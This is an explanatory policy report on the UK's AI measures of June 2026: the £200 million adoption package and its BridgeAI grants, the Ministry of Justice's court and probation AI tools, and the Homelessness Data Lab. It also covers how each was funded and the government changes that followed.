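# AI measures announced at London Tech Week 2026: the UK's £200 million adoption package, AI legal assistants for the Crown Court and the Homelessness Data Lab

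## What was announced in June 2026, and by whom

London Tech Week, an annual technology conference at Olympia in west London, ran from Monday 8 June to Wednesday 10 June 2026, and measures involving artificial intelligence (AI) were announced each day. On Monday, the UK government announced a package of more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI. On Tuesday, the Ministry of Justice announced AI tools for the criminal courts and the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. On Wednesday, Homewards, a programme Prince William launched to prevent homelessness, opened a Homelessness Data Lab, whose members want to find out whether they can use data to identify people who are close to losing their homes.

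AI adoption means organisations using AI in their ordinary work rather than building it. For example, a law firm adopts AI when it uses an AI program to search case law. All three measures concern adoption, but they differ in who pays, who will use the results and how much of each existed when it was announced.

### The three days

Ministers made the first announcement at the government's first AI Adoption Summit, held on 8 June at the Science Museum, away from the conference. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), had promised the summit in March. Reeves (2026), in *Mais Lecture 2026*, described a meeting between leading technology firms and companies ready to adopt AI. By June, trade unions had also been invited.

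Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the £200 million AI adoption package, which she called "initial" in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026). The largest item in the UK government's press release of the same day, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, is £100 million for BridgeAI, a programme that funds and supports AI projects in businesses. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, launched an advisory AI Growth Lab in her own speech, *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. Regulators in the lab will give practical guidance on how existing rules apply to AI products, starting with legal services. Reeves also named the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair of a new AI Economics Institute, which will study the effects of AI on jobs and growth.

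Keir Starmer, then prime minister, opened London Tech Week the same day and presented the separate AI Hardware Plan. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* puts the plan at £1.1 billion for British chip firms, computing power and skills. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) also promised an AI tool for job seekers and AI tutors for 450,000 children on free school meals. He said 1.7 million workers had already received AI training. That figure is probably too high, because the UK government counted 1.7 million completed courses, and one worker can take several.

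David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, spoke at Olympia on Tuesday 9 June. He reported one working product, Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that records and transcribes probation officers' meetings with offenders. According to the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, every probation officer in England and Wales already had it.

The other measures had not yet started. Lammy announced AI legal assistants for routine casework such as legal research and case analysis. Judges were also planning to use a separate AI tool for listing, which means deciding when, where and before which judge a court will hear each case. Ministers hope both tools will reduce the backlog of unfinished cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* put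 the backlog at 80,200 cases at the end of 2025.

The opening line of the press release overstates progress by describing a government that already "pilots" AI in the Crown Court. The plan further down is to develop the assistants, try them in controlled settings and only then consider them for the courts. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet developed the technology.

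Prince William launched the Homelessness Data Lab at Olympia on 10 June, the final day of the event (London Tech Week, 2026). Homewards runs the Lab with LandAid, a property industry charity, and Salesforce, an American business software company. According to LandAid, the Lab had more than 25 member organisations at its launch, including Accenture, Bloomberg, NatWest Group and VodafoneThree. The members will develop time-limited projects and test them in the places where Homewards works.

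### Two common errors

Some reporters conflated these announcements. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* opens with a list of what the UK government announced that week, which includes the Data Lab. The article doesn't mention until much later that Homewards launched it.

The Data Lab is a charity's project. The Royal Foundation's *Homewards announces the launch of the Homelessness Data Lab* (2026) names LandAid and Salesforce as delivery partners, but no government department. Neither Starmer nor Kendall mentioned the Lab in their speeches that week. Homewards' page *The Homelessness Data Lab* does list local authorities, alongside homelessness charities, as the bodies the companies will work with on their projects. A council that joins a project will have its own duties towards the people whose records it holds. But no minister launched the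 Lab or promised results from it, and Parliament cannot question a minister about its progress as it can question the Justice Secretary about the court tools.

The £200 million is mostly for private firms and workers. The other error is to take it for a fund for public services, which a reader may do because ministers announced it in the same week as tools for courts and probation. The UK government described it as support "to help companies in Britain adopt AI". Its main items are BridgeAI, which will match British companies with British AI suppliers, and money to help local businesses and train local workers. Some of it will sponsor industry placements for students on AI scholarships.

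Of the three measures, then, only the justice tools are chiefly a government deployment in public services. Starmer's AI tutors and his tool for job seekers are also public services, but they belong to neither the adoption package nor the justice plan. The AI legal assistants are for Crown Court casework and can be confused with the AI Growth Lab, which Lammy's department mentioned in its own press release because the Lab begins with legal services. The Lab is for law firms and technology companies that want to bring AI products to market.

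### Who runs what, and where

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran most of the adoption package in June 2026. Innovate UK, a public agency that supports business innovation, runs BridgeAI. The Ministry of Justice (MoJ) is responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales, and its agency HM Courts and Tribunals Service runs the courts from day to day. The Royal Foundation is the charity of the Prince and Princess of Wales. Its five-year programme, Homewards, began in June 2023, according to Technology Magazine's *Prince William launches UK's first Homelessness Data Lab*.

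The three measures cover different parts of the country. Ministers offered the adoption package to businesses and workers across the UK, and the UK government's January progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), promises nationwide access to BridgeAI. One strand of the package goes only to AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres and helps with planning and energy. At the end of January there were five zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland, but none in Northern Ireland.

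The justice tools are for England and Wales only, because Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal courts and arrangements for supervising offenders. The Data Lab covers all four UK nations, but in only six locations: Aberdeen, Lambeth in south London, Newport in Wales, Sheffield, the south-coast area of Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole, and Northern Ireland, which counts as a single location.

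### The aim of adopting AI fastest in the G7

Kendall and Reeves both presented the package as a step towards making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large advanced economies. Kendall had set out this aim in a speech at Bloomberg's London offices on 28 January 2026.

In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) said that the UK should not try to build more or bigger data centres than the United States or China. She argued that the countries that gained most from past general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, were the ones that adopted them most broadly and deeply. These were not always the countries that made the first discovery. By this reasoning, a country that ranks third in building AI can still benefit from it the most. Wide use also creates demand for further inventions.

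The government put the aim in writing the next day, in its progress report on the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Reeves repeated it in her lecture on 17 March. *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association techUK, cites that lecture for the aim, though Kendall had announced it seven weeks earlier. Kendall had also spoken in January of two parts of the June package, expanding BridgeAI and giving £5 million to each Growth Zone.

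At the summit, Reeves also made an economic case for AI, citing an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that over ten years AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. That estimate covers AI as a whole and doesn't show how much the £200 million package would contribute.

A bigger difficulty is that ministers never said how they would measure success, so nobody can show whether the UK has met the aim. They gave no starting figure or deadline, and did not say whether they would count firms, workers or hours of use. The word "fastest" is also ambiguous. Reeves spoke in March of the fastest rate of adoption, but a country where few firms use AI can have the highest growth rate and still have fewer users than its neighbours.

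### A new prime minister and new ministers

The government that made these announcements was replaced in July. On 22 June, twelve days after the Data Lab launch, Starmer said he would step down (Daily Sabah, *Starmer steps down as UK PM, leaving door ajar for Labour rival*, 2026). Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, was the only candidate to succeed him as Labour leader. Burnham had nominations from 379 of the party's 403 MPs when Labour confirmed him on 17 July (AP, *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party*, 2026). He became prime minister on 20 July (Frayer, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, 2026).

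Reeves, Kendall and Lammy all left the government. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists John Healey as Chancellor of the Exchequer and Alex Norris as Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary. In those posts, Healey launched a competition for British AI companies on 31 August, and Norris announced changes to the government's Courts Bill on 4 October.

Kendall has no direct successor, because Burnham abolished the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from July, divides the work of DSIT among three others:

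- The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models.
- Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, under Lisa Nandy, received telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

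Kanishka Narayan is Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and the right to attend Cabinet. He is the closest equivalent to a technology secretary for AI. The fact sheet does not cover AI adoption by private firms, which is the main purpose of the £200 million. The business department is most likely to be responsible for it, since its new brief includes helping innovative firms to start and grow.

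There are signs of continuity. In the UK government's 31 August announcement, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, Healey confirmed plans to open the AI Economics Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries. Sarah Sackman, a justice minister under Starmer, kept her job under Burnham. In September, Rose (2026) reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* that Sackman did not want courts "stuck in the analogue age" while City of London law firms worked at the cutting edge of AI. Her support keeps the court tools on the agenda but does not show that anyone has built them.

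The table lists each measure as it stood on the day it was announced. The justice tools have separate rows because they were at different stages.

| Measure | Announced by | Intended users | Status on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption package (more than £200 million) | Liz Kendall and Rachel Reeves, 8 June | Mainly private firms and workers | Planned, partly as expansions of existing programmes |
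| AI legal assistants | David Lammy, 9 June | Legal professionals and staff in the Crown Court | Planned, with development still to come |
| AI listing tool | David Lammy, 9 June | Judges | Planned |
| Justice Transcribe | David Lammy, 9 June | Probation officers in England and Wales | Existing |
| Homelessness Data Lab | Homewards, with LandAid and Salesforce, 10 June | Councils, charities and frontline services in six locations | Exploratory |

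## What the £200 million adoption package pays for

Ministers described the package in three documents, none of which lists all the sums. The UK government's press release gives four. Kendall added a fifth at the summit, £20 million for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance. The government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published the same day, confirms that this money is part of the package.

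| Item | Sum | Who benefits | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAI | £100 million | British AI suppliers and the businesses that test their products | Innovate UK |
| New adoption initiatives, including Tech Towns | £53 million | No breakdown given | DSIT, until July 2026 |
| Spärck AI Scholarships | £4 million | Up to 50 students on industry placements | DSIT, until July 2026 |
| AI Growth Zones | £5 million per zone | Local businesses and workers | Not stated |
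| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | £20 million | Young people looking for a first job | Co-chairs from a trade union and an industry body |

About half of the money is for BridgeAI, through which a British AI company and a business customer apply together for a grant to test a product in live operations. The smallest item, £4 million for the Spärck scholarships, places master's students with employers such as BT, HSBC and Universal Music Group. If that money pays only for 50 placements, each costs £80,000.

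### Adding up the items

The five AI Growth Zones that existed in January account for £25 million. Adding BridgeAI (£100 million), the new initiatives (£53 million) and the Alliance (£20 million) gives £198 million, slightly less than the £200 million ministers announced. The scholarships bring the total to £202 million.

The press release doesn't make clear whether the £4 million for scholarships is part of the £53 million or additional to it. The line introducing the scholarships comes just after the £53 million and begins "This will also include", where "This" could mean the £53 million or the whole package. It more likely means the whole package, because with five zones the total exceeds £200 million only if the scholarships are added separately. With a sixth zone, the total would be £203 million even without adding them.

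The Alliance's £20 million might also be part of the £53 million, because the press release does not mention the Alliance. In that case the items total £178 million or £182 million, and the government would need at least four more zones, or spending it did not name, to pass £200 million. The simplest explanation is that all five items are separate and the package is worth £202 million.

### How much is new

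Less than half of the package was new in June. Excluding BridgeAI and the Growth Zone money, which Kendall had already mentioned in January, leaves £77 million, or £73 million if the scholarships are part of the £53 million.

Some of the BridgeAI money may be older still. According to the press release, the government was expanding the scheme "with £100m", but Kendall spoke of expanding it "to £100m", which would include whatever BridgeAI already had. The government also said it had "ringfenced" the package, or reserved the money for this purpose, which it could have done within DSIT's existing budget. Neither the press release nor the speech gives the years over which the money will be spent, so nobody can work out an annual figure from them.

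The £200 million package does not appear to double-count any of the £2.5 billion that Reeves announced in March. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* divides that money between quantum technology and a £500 million fund for British AI companies, and lists none of the items announced in June.

TechFirst is easier to confuse with the package because its budget is also about £200 million. It is a separate DSIT programme that teaches technology skills to young people. The UK government's interim response puts its budget at £200 million, while Kendall put it at £187 million. Kendall said it would help a million young people, with a new target for 40% of them to be in the most disadvantaged schools. The response also mentions new TechFirst training schemes in the North West and North East of England. These appear to be the AI bootcamps for school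 leavers and the job placements that Kendall announced at the summit, so they are probably not funded by the adoption package either.

The press release also lists many promises by private companies, none of which count towards the £200 million. Multiverse, a training company, planned to create 200 jobs, and the American AI developer Reflection planned to hire more than 100 people in the UK within a year.

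### Barnsley and the Tech Towns

Tech Towns are the part of the package that reaches public services. The programme concentrates on AI adoption in one town at a time, and Barnsley in South Yorkshire was the first. The £53 million will pay for more towns, but ministers did not name them in June or say how much of the money would go to them.

Kendall credited Barnsley with pioneering the programme but gave no results from it, such as time or money saved. Her speech did not mention any school, clinic or council office there that had started using AI. The specific plans for Barnsley in the UK government's press release come from two companies, and neither plan puts AI into a public service. eBay will pilot AI training and peer-led learning in the town as part of a wider expansion of its training for sellers. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, signed a memorandum with DSIT to "explore" ways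 of supporting Barnsley and two national skills programmes.

The government itself concludes from the evidence that trying a policy on a small scale first shows what works and avoids costly failures. By that standard, ministers should have had results from Barnsley to show before announcing more towns.

### The Early Careers Jobs Alliance

The Alliance brings together employers, trade unions, training providers, researchers and young people to work out what a first job should look like when AI can do many junior tasks. Its co-chairs are Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, and Katie Gallagher, head of the industry body Manchester Digital. According to Kendall, it will map how entry-level work is changing, assess which skills it requires and consider how to redesign junior roles. It starts with digital and technology firms.

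The £20 million is a large sum for mapping and reports alone. Part of it should also pay for pilots, which techUK expected before the end of 2026, and for the "practical help" for businesses mentioned in the UK government's *Entry level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*. Ministers have not said how they will divide the money.

It is still unclear how much AI has contributed to the shortage of first jobs. Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* reports that 46% of large employers had cut entry-level roles in the past year, compared with 24% of small ones. It also reports that 60% of large employers said AI or automation had reduced such roles, compared with 24% of small ones. These figures reflect what employers believe, and employers may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales. Work Foundation's *First steps*, based on a survey of 1,001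 business leaders in May 2026, concludes that AI has so far had only a limited effect on employment, though concern about entry-level recruitment is growing. techUK found no causal evidence that AI was affecting entry-level hiring at scale, and argued for monitoring the data and acting early.

Simon Johnson, the chair of the AI Economics Institute, is more worried. In an interview with Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*, Johnson said it was too early to be sure, but that AI would probably replace many people who do routine work, including office workers at the start of their careers.

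### The AI Economics Institute and its data

The Treasury and DSIT set up the AI Economics Institute as a joint research organisation to settle such questions. Its remit includes whether regions, income groups and generations share the gains from AI. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it will collect and analyse evidence on AI's effects on the economy, and model what might happen under different assumptions about AI progress. It does not set policy, and it will publish only "selected" analysis.

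The Institute absorbed DSIT's AI and Future of Work Unit, taking over its programme and its access to LinkedIn data. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) reported the unit's January launch. Ministers named no budget for the Institute in June.

Much of its evidence on businesses will have to come from the businesses themselves. Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), companies promise to share aggregated data on their use of AI. This may include:

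- the uses they have found for AI
- what they are doing to support their staff
- how they are redesigning their business processes around it.

The data will be anonymised, and the government does not expect firms to provide anything sensitive or proprietary. According to a note under the agreement, firms "remain in control of what they choose to provide".

That last condition limits what the Institute can learn. A company can report a successful project and leave out a failed one, or describe its retraining scheme without saying how many jobs it has cut. The signatories are also an unusual group. The press release listed 33, and the agreement's own page listed 37. They include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, which sell AI to other businesses, and most of the rest are large companies. Small firms are represented mainly through the British Chambers of Commerce, a business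 association, so the agreement won't show how a typical small business uses AI. The Institute could correct for some of this with tax records and official surveys, and it plans to explore what HM Revenue and Customs and the Office for National Statistics can make available.

AI developers have another kind of evidence, because they can see which tasks people give to their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the UK government, which printed it in full in its paper on the Institute. The companies commit to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about AI use in the UK, building on what they already publish. The statement does not name any dataset that they must hand over. The government promised to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June.

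Johnson also chairs a Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize, for organisations whose use of AI benefits their staff. An organisation can qualify by helping workers do their present tasks better, giving them new abilities or creating new kinds of work. A panel will choose three winners from a published shortlist of 50, and business school professors will turn the winning examples into teaching cases. techUK welcomed this because its members lack practical examples to copy. The prize will be weak evidence of how common good practice is, since organisations have to be nominated and have a strong incentive to put forward their best work.

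### The AI Champions' plans

The government had appointed eight AI Champions, one for each sector in its Industrial Strategy, and asked them how their sectors could adopt AI faster. It published six of the resulting plans on 8 June, though the clean energy plan was an interim version. Reeves promised that the financial services plan would follow on 14 July. techUK could not find a plan for defence.

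These plans are advice to the UK government, which describes them in its interim response as independent and "not formally part of government strategy". It still expects the £200 million to support their leading proposals. One of these, the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, was funded from the start. Gallagher, the Champion for digital and technologies, proposed the alliance and now co-chairs it.

The summaries in the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) vary considerably in detail. The manufacturing plan sets out clear steps in which a factory looks for uses of AI, tests one in realistic conditions and then extends it across production. Its author, Chris Dungey, also wants "lighthouse" factories that already use AI throughout their operations to show others how it works. The life sciences plan proposes a framework under which a human always makes the final decision in important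 processes. The plan would also let approved researchers run AI models on NHS data without the data leaving a secure system. In professional services, the problem is partly management, because employees are taking up AI tools quickly but their firms have been slower to reorganise work around them.

The Champions agree that many firms do not know what to use AI for. Finding useful examples and spreading them through a sector costs little compared with grants. The government agreed to meet the Champions every quarter to follow progress, but it did not attach a sum or a deadline to most of their recommendations.

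### What 1.7 million courses show

AI Skills Boost, the government's free online training programme, is older than the package. By April 2026, people had completed 1.7 million courses. The government wants to train 10 million workers by 2030, almost a third of the workforce, including 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses.

The number shows that people, or at least their employers, want the training. It doesn't measure progress towards the government's target, because it counts courses rather than people, and the training is open to all UK adults, including those who are not working. If every course had gone to a different worker, the programme would be 17% of the way to its target, but the true share is probably lower.

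A count of courses also doesn't measure whether people learned something, used AI at work as a result and did their jobs better. A follow-up survey of learners could measure part of this, and a comparison with similar workers who had not taken a course would show more. Neither Kendall nor the press release cited such a study.

### Assurance and a say for workers

The package's main safeguard is voluntary AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating an AI system so that others can judge whether to trust it. The government has set up an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, to turn this work into a recognised profession. According to techUK, in its first year the Consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance professionals need and list the information that clients should give them.

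The last task is the most useful in the short term, because an outside checker can do little with a system whose owner withholds its test results or training data. But the Consortium cannot make companies open their records or require businesses that adopt AI with public money to have their systems checked. A certification scheme may follow, probably starting with people who audit AI systems.

The Consortium also has a commercial purpose. The government expects the British assurance market to be worth £18.8 billion a year by 2035, up from just over £1 billion in 2024. techUK, whose members build, buy and sell AI, leads the Consortium's industry advisory group. Industry knowledge will help make the standards workable, but companies that want to sell AI quickly also have an interest in keeping them lenient. Kendall listed an £11 million AI Assurance Fund, which is separate from the package,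 among the government's existing measures.

The second safeguard is a promise that workers will have a say in how their employers introduce AI. Kendall said change should happen "with them and not to them" and urged employers to talk to staff and unions. There is a business reason for this as well as a moral one, as the government's interim response cites evidence from earlier technologies that adoption is faster and deeper when workers are involved.

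Yet Kendall announced no new right to consultation and did not make consultation a condition of any grant, so the package adds no protection for workers whose employers bring in AI without asking them. Unions gained a formal role in the Alliance, but its remit is entry-level jobs and it has no power over individual workplaces.

### How unions, businesses and critics responded

Union reactions ranged from welcome to impatience. Clancy, who had agreed to co-chair the Alliance, welcomed it in Workplace Journal's *Government launches AI jobs scheme for young people* (2026). The Trades Union Congress (TUC), to which most British unions belong, called the measures "tentative first steps". Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say* also reported a demand for a "digital dividend" for workers.

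The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In January, Clancy said workers would benefit only with "a real voice in the process", according to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*. He also warned that cutting junior jobs now could leave employers short of experienced staff later. A report from the Alliance would not by itself address either concern.

Kendall had already accepted part of the criticism at the summit, saying that some jobs were at risk and that most of the public expected AI to remove more jobs than it created or improved. Kendall proposed helping people move between jobs and shaping the technology, arguing that a pause would leave others to exploit it. In July, Narayan, the new AI minister, wrote that the public was right to worry about jobs and the pace of change, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged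 with new business department*. Neither minister's reply included the firmer commitments to workers that the unions wanted.

Businesses mostly liked the package but doubted the government would deliver it. techUK called it "a starting point" and formed a coalition of trade associations to hold the government to its promises. It also asked for clear standards on how the Institute will hold, link and use company data. *The adoption decade* (2026), a report by the employers' organisation CBI and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, appeared after Burnham had broken up DSIT. It found that businesses, especially small ones, struggle to find advice that fits them among many scattered sources. It argued that the UK has enough strategy and now needs someone to carry it out. It proposed a temporary delivery group for business adoption, with named people responsible for each action, and a consistent national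 way to measure how deeply firms use AI. The measure would help to judge progress towards the G7 aim, which has no agreed yardstick.

Two criticisms came from outside business and the unions. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had argued for better projections of AI's effect on productivity. The AI Economics Institute could supply them. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, wanted regulation that applies across all sectors, because public bodies increasingly use AI in benefits, policing and border control. The package has no such rules and instead offers businesses guidance on existing law through the AI Growth Lab.

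### What has happened since June

The new government has kept parts of the package but disrupted the arrangements for running it. Two days after Burnham took office, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers were pressing ministers to clarify funding and strategy for AI and science. By September, ministers admitted that parts of the former DSIT had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The UK government's July fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government. The CBI and Oliver Wyman expect it to lead on public-sector adoption, so they want a separate group for business.

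The AI Economics Institute has fared best, although one of its two parent departments no longer exists. In August, Healey planned to open it to G7 cooperation, but only to share information and evidence where that is in the UK's interest. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. The Institute will probably receive at least some of this money because it studies that subject. Healey also launched a £100 million competition in August that pays British AI companies to develop products for public bodies such as the NHS. This fund is separate from BridgeAI's £100 million.

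The Alliance's first report was due in the autumn but does not appear to have come out by early December. Its final report is due in summer 2027. The companies in the Insights Agreement promised to meet again after six months, on about 8 December 2026, to review progress.

Ministers now make smaller claims about what AI adoption is worth. In November Narayan disclosed that a £400 billion estimate of the gains from AI had come from a report that Google commissioned (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. That is still near the top of the range in June's interim response, which puts the gain at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. Reeves gave a later date for the top figure, telling the summit that the gain could reach £140 billion by 2035. All of these forecasts are for AI as a whole. The CBI and Oliver Wyman,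 who strongly favour adoption, judged that it was too early to see any effect on national output.

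## BridgeAI: grants for firms to test AI

Innovate UK has run BridgeAI since 2023, so its earlier grants give some idea of what the £100 million in the adoption package might achieve.

In June, the UK government published only an outline of BridgeAI's new phase. The programme matches suppliers with customers, and the two apply together and then test the product in live operations. Innovate UK's past competitions are the best guide to the detailed rules.

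### How firms apply

The Innovation Exchange, a BridgeAI competition from 2025, started with a customer's problem. Its four "challenge holders" were the Bicycle Association (a trade body), the construction company United Living, the planning consultancy Lichfields and the walking and cycling charity Sustrans. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Innovation Exchange* sets out the process:

1. Each challenge holder described a problem and what a solution should do. The Bicycle Association wanted small firms to be able to question its market data in plain English, because only larger firms with analysts made full use of it.
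2. AI developers had a month to apply, and could enter for up to two of the challenges.
3. Assessors scored the written answers, and Innovate UK invited selected applicants to an interview. The challenge holders helped to judge the proposals against published criteria.
4. Each winner had three to five months to build a proof of concept, an early version that shows whether an idea works. They had to work closely with the challenge holder and test the tool on real or synthetic data.

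The new phase is more ambitious because it requires live operation, and a test on synthetic data would not count. It also requires a joint application, whereas developers entered the Innovation Exchange alone.

Firms could apply jointly in an earlier competition for AI tools that train workers, described in Innovate UK's *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*. To count as a collaboration, the lead firm and at least one partner both had to claim funding. The two competitions had quite different terms:

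| | Innovation Exchange | AI training tools |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | Up to £200,000 | Up to £2 million |
| Who could lead | A small or medium-sized firm, or a research organisation | A business of any size, if the project included a small or medium-sized firm |
| Size of grant | £25,000 to £50,000 | £50,000 to £100,000 |
| Share of a firm's costs covered | Up to 100% | Up to 70% for small firms, 60% for medium-sized and 50% for large |
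| Length of project | 3 to 5 months | 6 to 10 months |
| Customer's role | Set the problem and help judge proposals | Pilot the tool |

In both, applicants had to be registered in the UK, do the work mainly or wholly there and plan to exploit the results from or in the UK. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI Supply Chain Demonstrator* offered much larger grants, of up to £2 million, for projects to make supply chains more efficient.

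Under the rules for training tools, a small AI company with £80,000 of costs could claim £56,000, and a large customer with £40,000 of costs could claim £20,000. They would have to cover the remaining £44,000 themselves. A customer that pays part of the cost has a reason to choose something it expects to use. Full funding makes it easier for a small developer to take part, but a fully funded project is weaker evidence that anyone values the product.

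Assessors in the Innovation Exchange scored the idea, the maturity of the technology, the data-handling plan and the team. Projects also needed a measure of success, such as time or money saved, and a plan for wider use. For the training tools, several questions covered the applicant's own market and growth. Those questions help identify promising suppliers, but are less useful for judging whether the customer will still be using the tool a year later.

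### What the first £100 million paid for

The first phase also had £100 million. According to the Hartree Centre's *Innovate UK Launches £100 Million AI Fund for UK Business* (2023), the money came from Innovate UK and the Technologies Mission Fund of its parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

Innovate UK awards the grants, and four partners provide most of the other help. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, supplies scientific advisers. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, offers technical help through vouchers worth up to £15,000. BSI, the national standards body, teaches firms how to manage AI. Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre, runs accelerators in which start-ups work on problems that larger companies set.

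By the end of 2025 the programme had supported more than 5,000 organisations and allocated £74.6 million in grants, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). People had completed more than 1,700 of its AI courses. In June 2025 the number of organisations was 3,400 (Innovate UK, 2025).

The 2026 report also gives a total of more than 820 funded projects, which would make the average grant about £91,000. This total is probably a mistaken count of organisations, since the report's page on grants lists 417 projects and 824 organisations. With 417 projects, the average grant was about £179,000.

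All these figures count activity. "Supported" could mean anything from a large grant to a few hours of advice. Three other figures in the report come closer to measuring results:

- Between 60% and 70% of firms that received vouchers reported lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency.
- 69% of the small and medium-sized firms that worked with scientific advisers reported measurable technical or organisational progress.
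- 93% of the start-ups from the accelerators were still operating and growing.

The first two rely on what firms said about themselves, and the third does not show how many of the start-ups would have survived without help. More importantly, none of them covers the grants, which accounted for about three-quarters of the money. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI three years on* (2026) mentions "measurable outcomes", including improved productivity, among the firms at its annual showcase, but gives no figures. Digital Catapult wrote the 2026 report for Innovate UK while delivering part of the programme, so it has an interest in a favourable account.

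The accelerators brought together 43 start-ups and 14 larger companies but led to only three continuing partnerships between suppliers and customers.

### One project: AI for building surveys

MapMortar makes software for planning retrofits, which are upgrades that reduce the energy existing buildings use. Surveyors normally have to classify the outside of each building and enter the details into an energy model. This is slow for a landlord or council with thousands of properties.

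MapMortar used a BridgeAI feasibility grant to work with researchers at University College London on AI that classifies the facades and feeds the results directly into the energy model. In early pilots, the tool raised productivity in these surveys by up to 40%. A major landlord that had tried the tool then extended it to its whole portfolio, and MapMortar built the tool into its app.

The landlord's decision to use more of the product after testing it is better evidence than the 40% figure. "Up to 40%" is the best result rather than a typical one, and Innovate UK doesn't say how many surveys the figure covers or whether the AI was as accurate as the surveyors.

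Other outcomes are still forecasts. Papermill, a design software company, received £142,000 to develop AI that copies a company's visual style from its website. One customer, VeryConnect, expects the tool to cut the time needed to set up a client's platform from about two hours to under five minutes. The value of that saving depends on how many clients VeryConnect sets up.

The targets for the Bicycle Association's challenge were 25% less time spent on searching and analysis within six months, and five times as many active users. The 2026 report describes the challenge but gives no result for either target. It may have been too early to measure either, since the projects could run until the end of February 2026.

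### From four sectors to the Industrial Strategy

BridgeAI began with construction, agriculture and food processing, the creative industries, and transport and logistics. Innovate UK's *BridgeAI*, the programme's web page, explains that these sectors had high growth potential but used little AI. In June 2026 the page still named them as the programme's focus.

Ministers had already pledged to extend BridgeAI across the government's Industrial Strategy priorities, according to *Training*, a parliamentary answer from December (Narayan, 2025). The strategy covers eight sectors: advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, defence, digital and technologies, financial services, life sciences, and professional and business services. Only the creative industries are also on BridgeAI's existing list.

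The case for the change is that these sectors have more to gain from AI. The five sectors where the OECD projects AI could raise productivity most are all in the Industrial Strategy. Innovate UK also wants the next phase to build large British AI companies by developing products that many customers can use. Banks and manufacturers may offer suppliers a bigger market than farms and building firms do.

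Firms in the Industrial Strategy sectors already use AI more than the average firm. More of the grants may therefore go to companies that would have bought AI anyway, while builders, farmers and hauliers could lose a source of help. Some may still qualify, for example if Innovate UK treats food processing as manufacturing, but it has not published the rules. The programme's two aims are also in tension, because a supplier that wants to grow quickly will look for a capable customer with money to spend, which is rarely the kind of firm that most needs help with AI.

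### Why firms do not use AI

Over 20% of UK businesses used AI in June 2025, up from 15% in September 2024, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures in Innovate UK's report. The ONS survey excludes finance firms. The rates in Sweden and Denmark were 25% and 28% in 2024, though the surveys used different methods. The UK government considers Britain comparable with Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. It also notes that many firms use AI only for existing tasks such as drafting emails, so the share of firms that have changed how they work is probably much lower.

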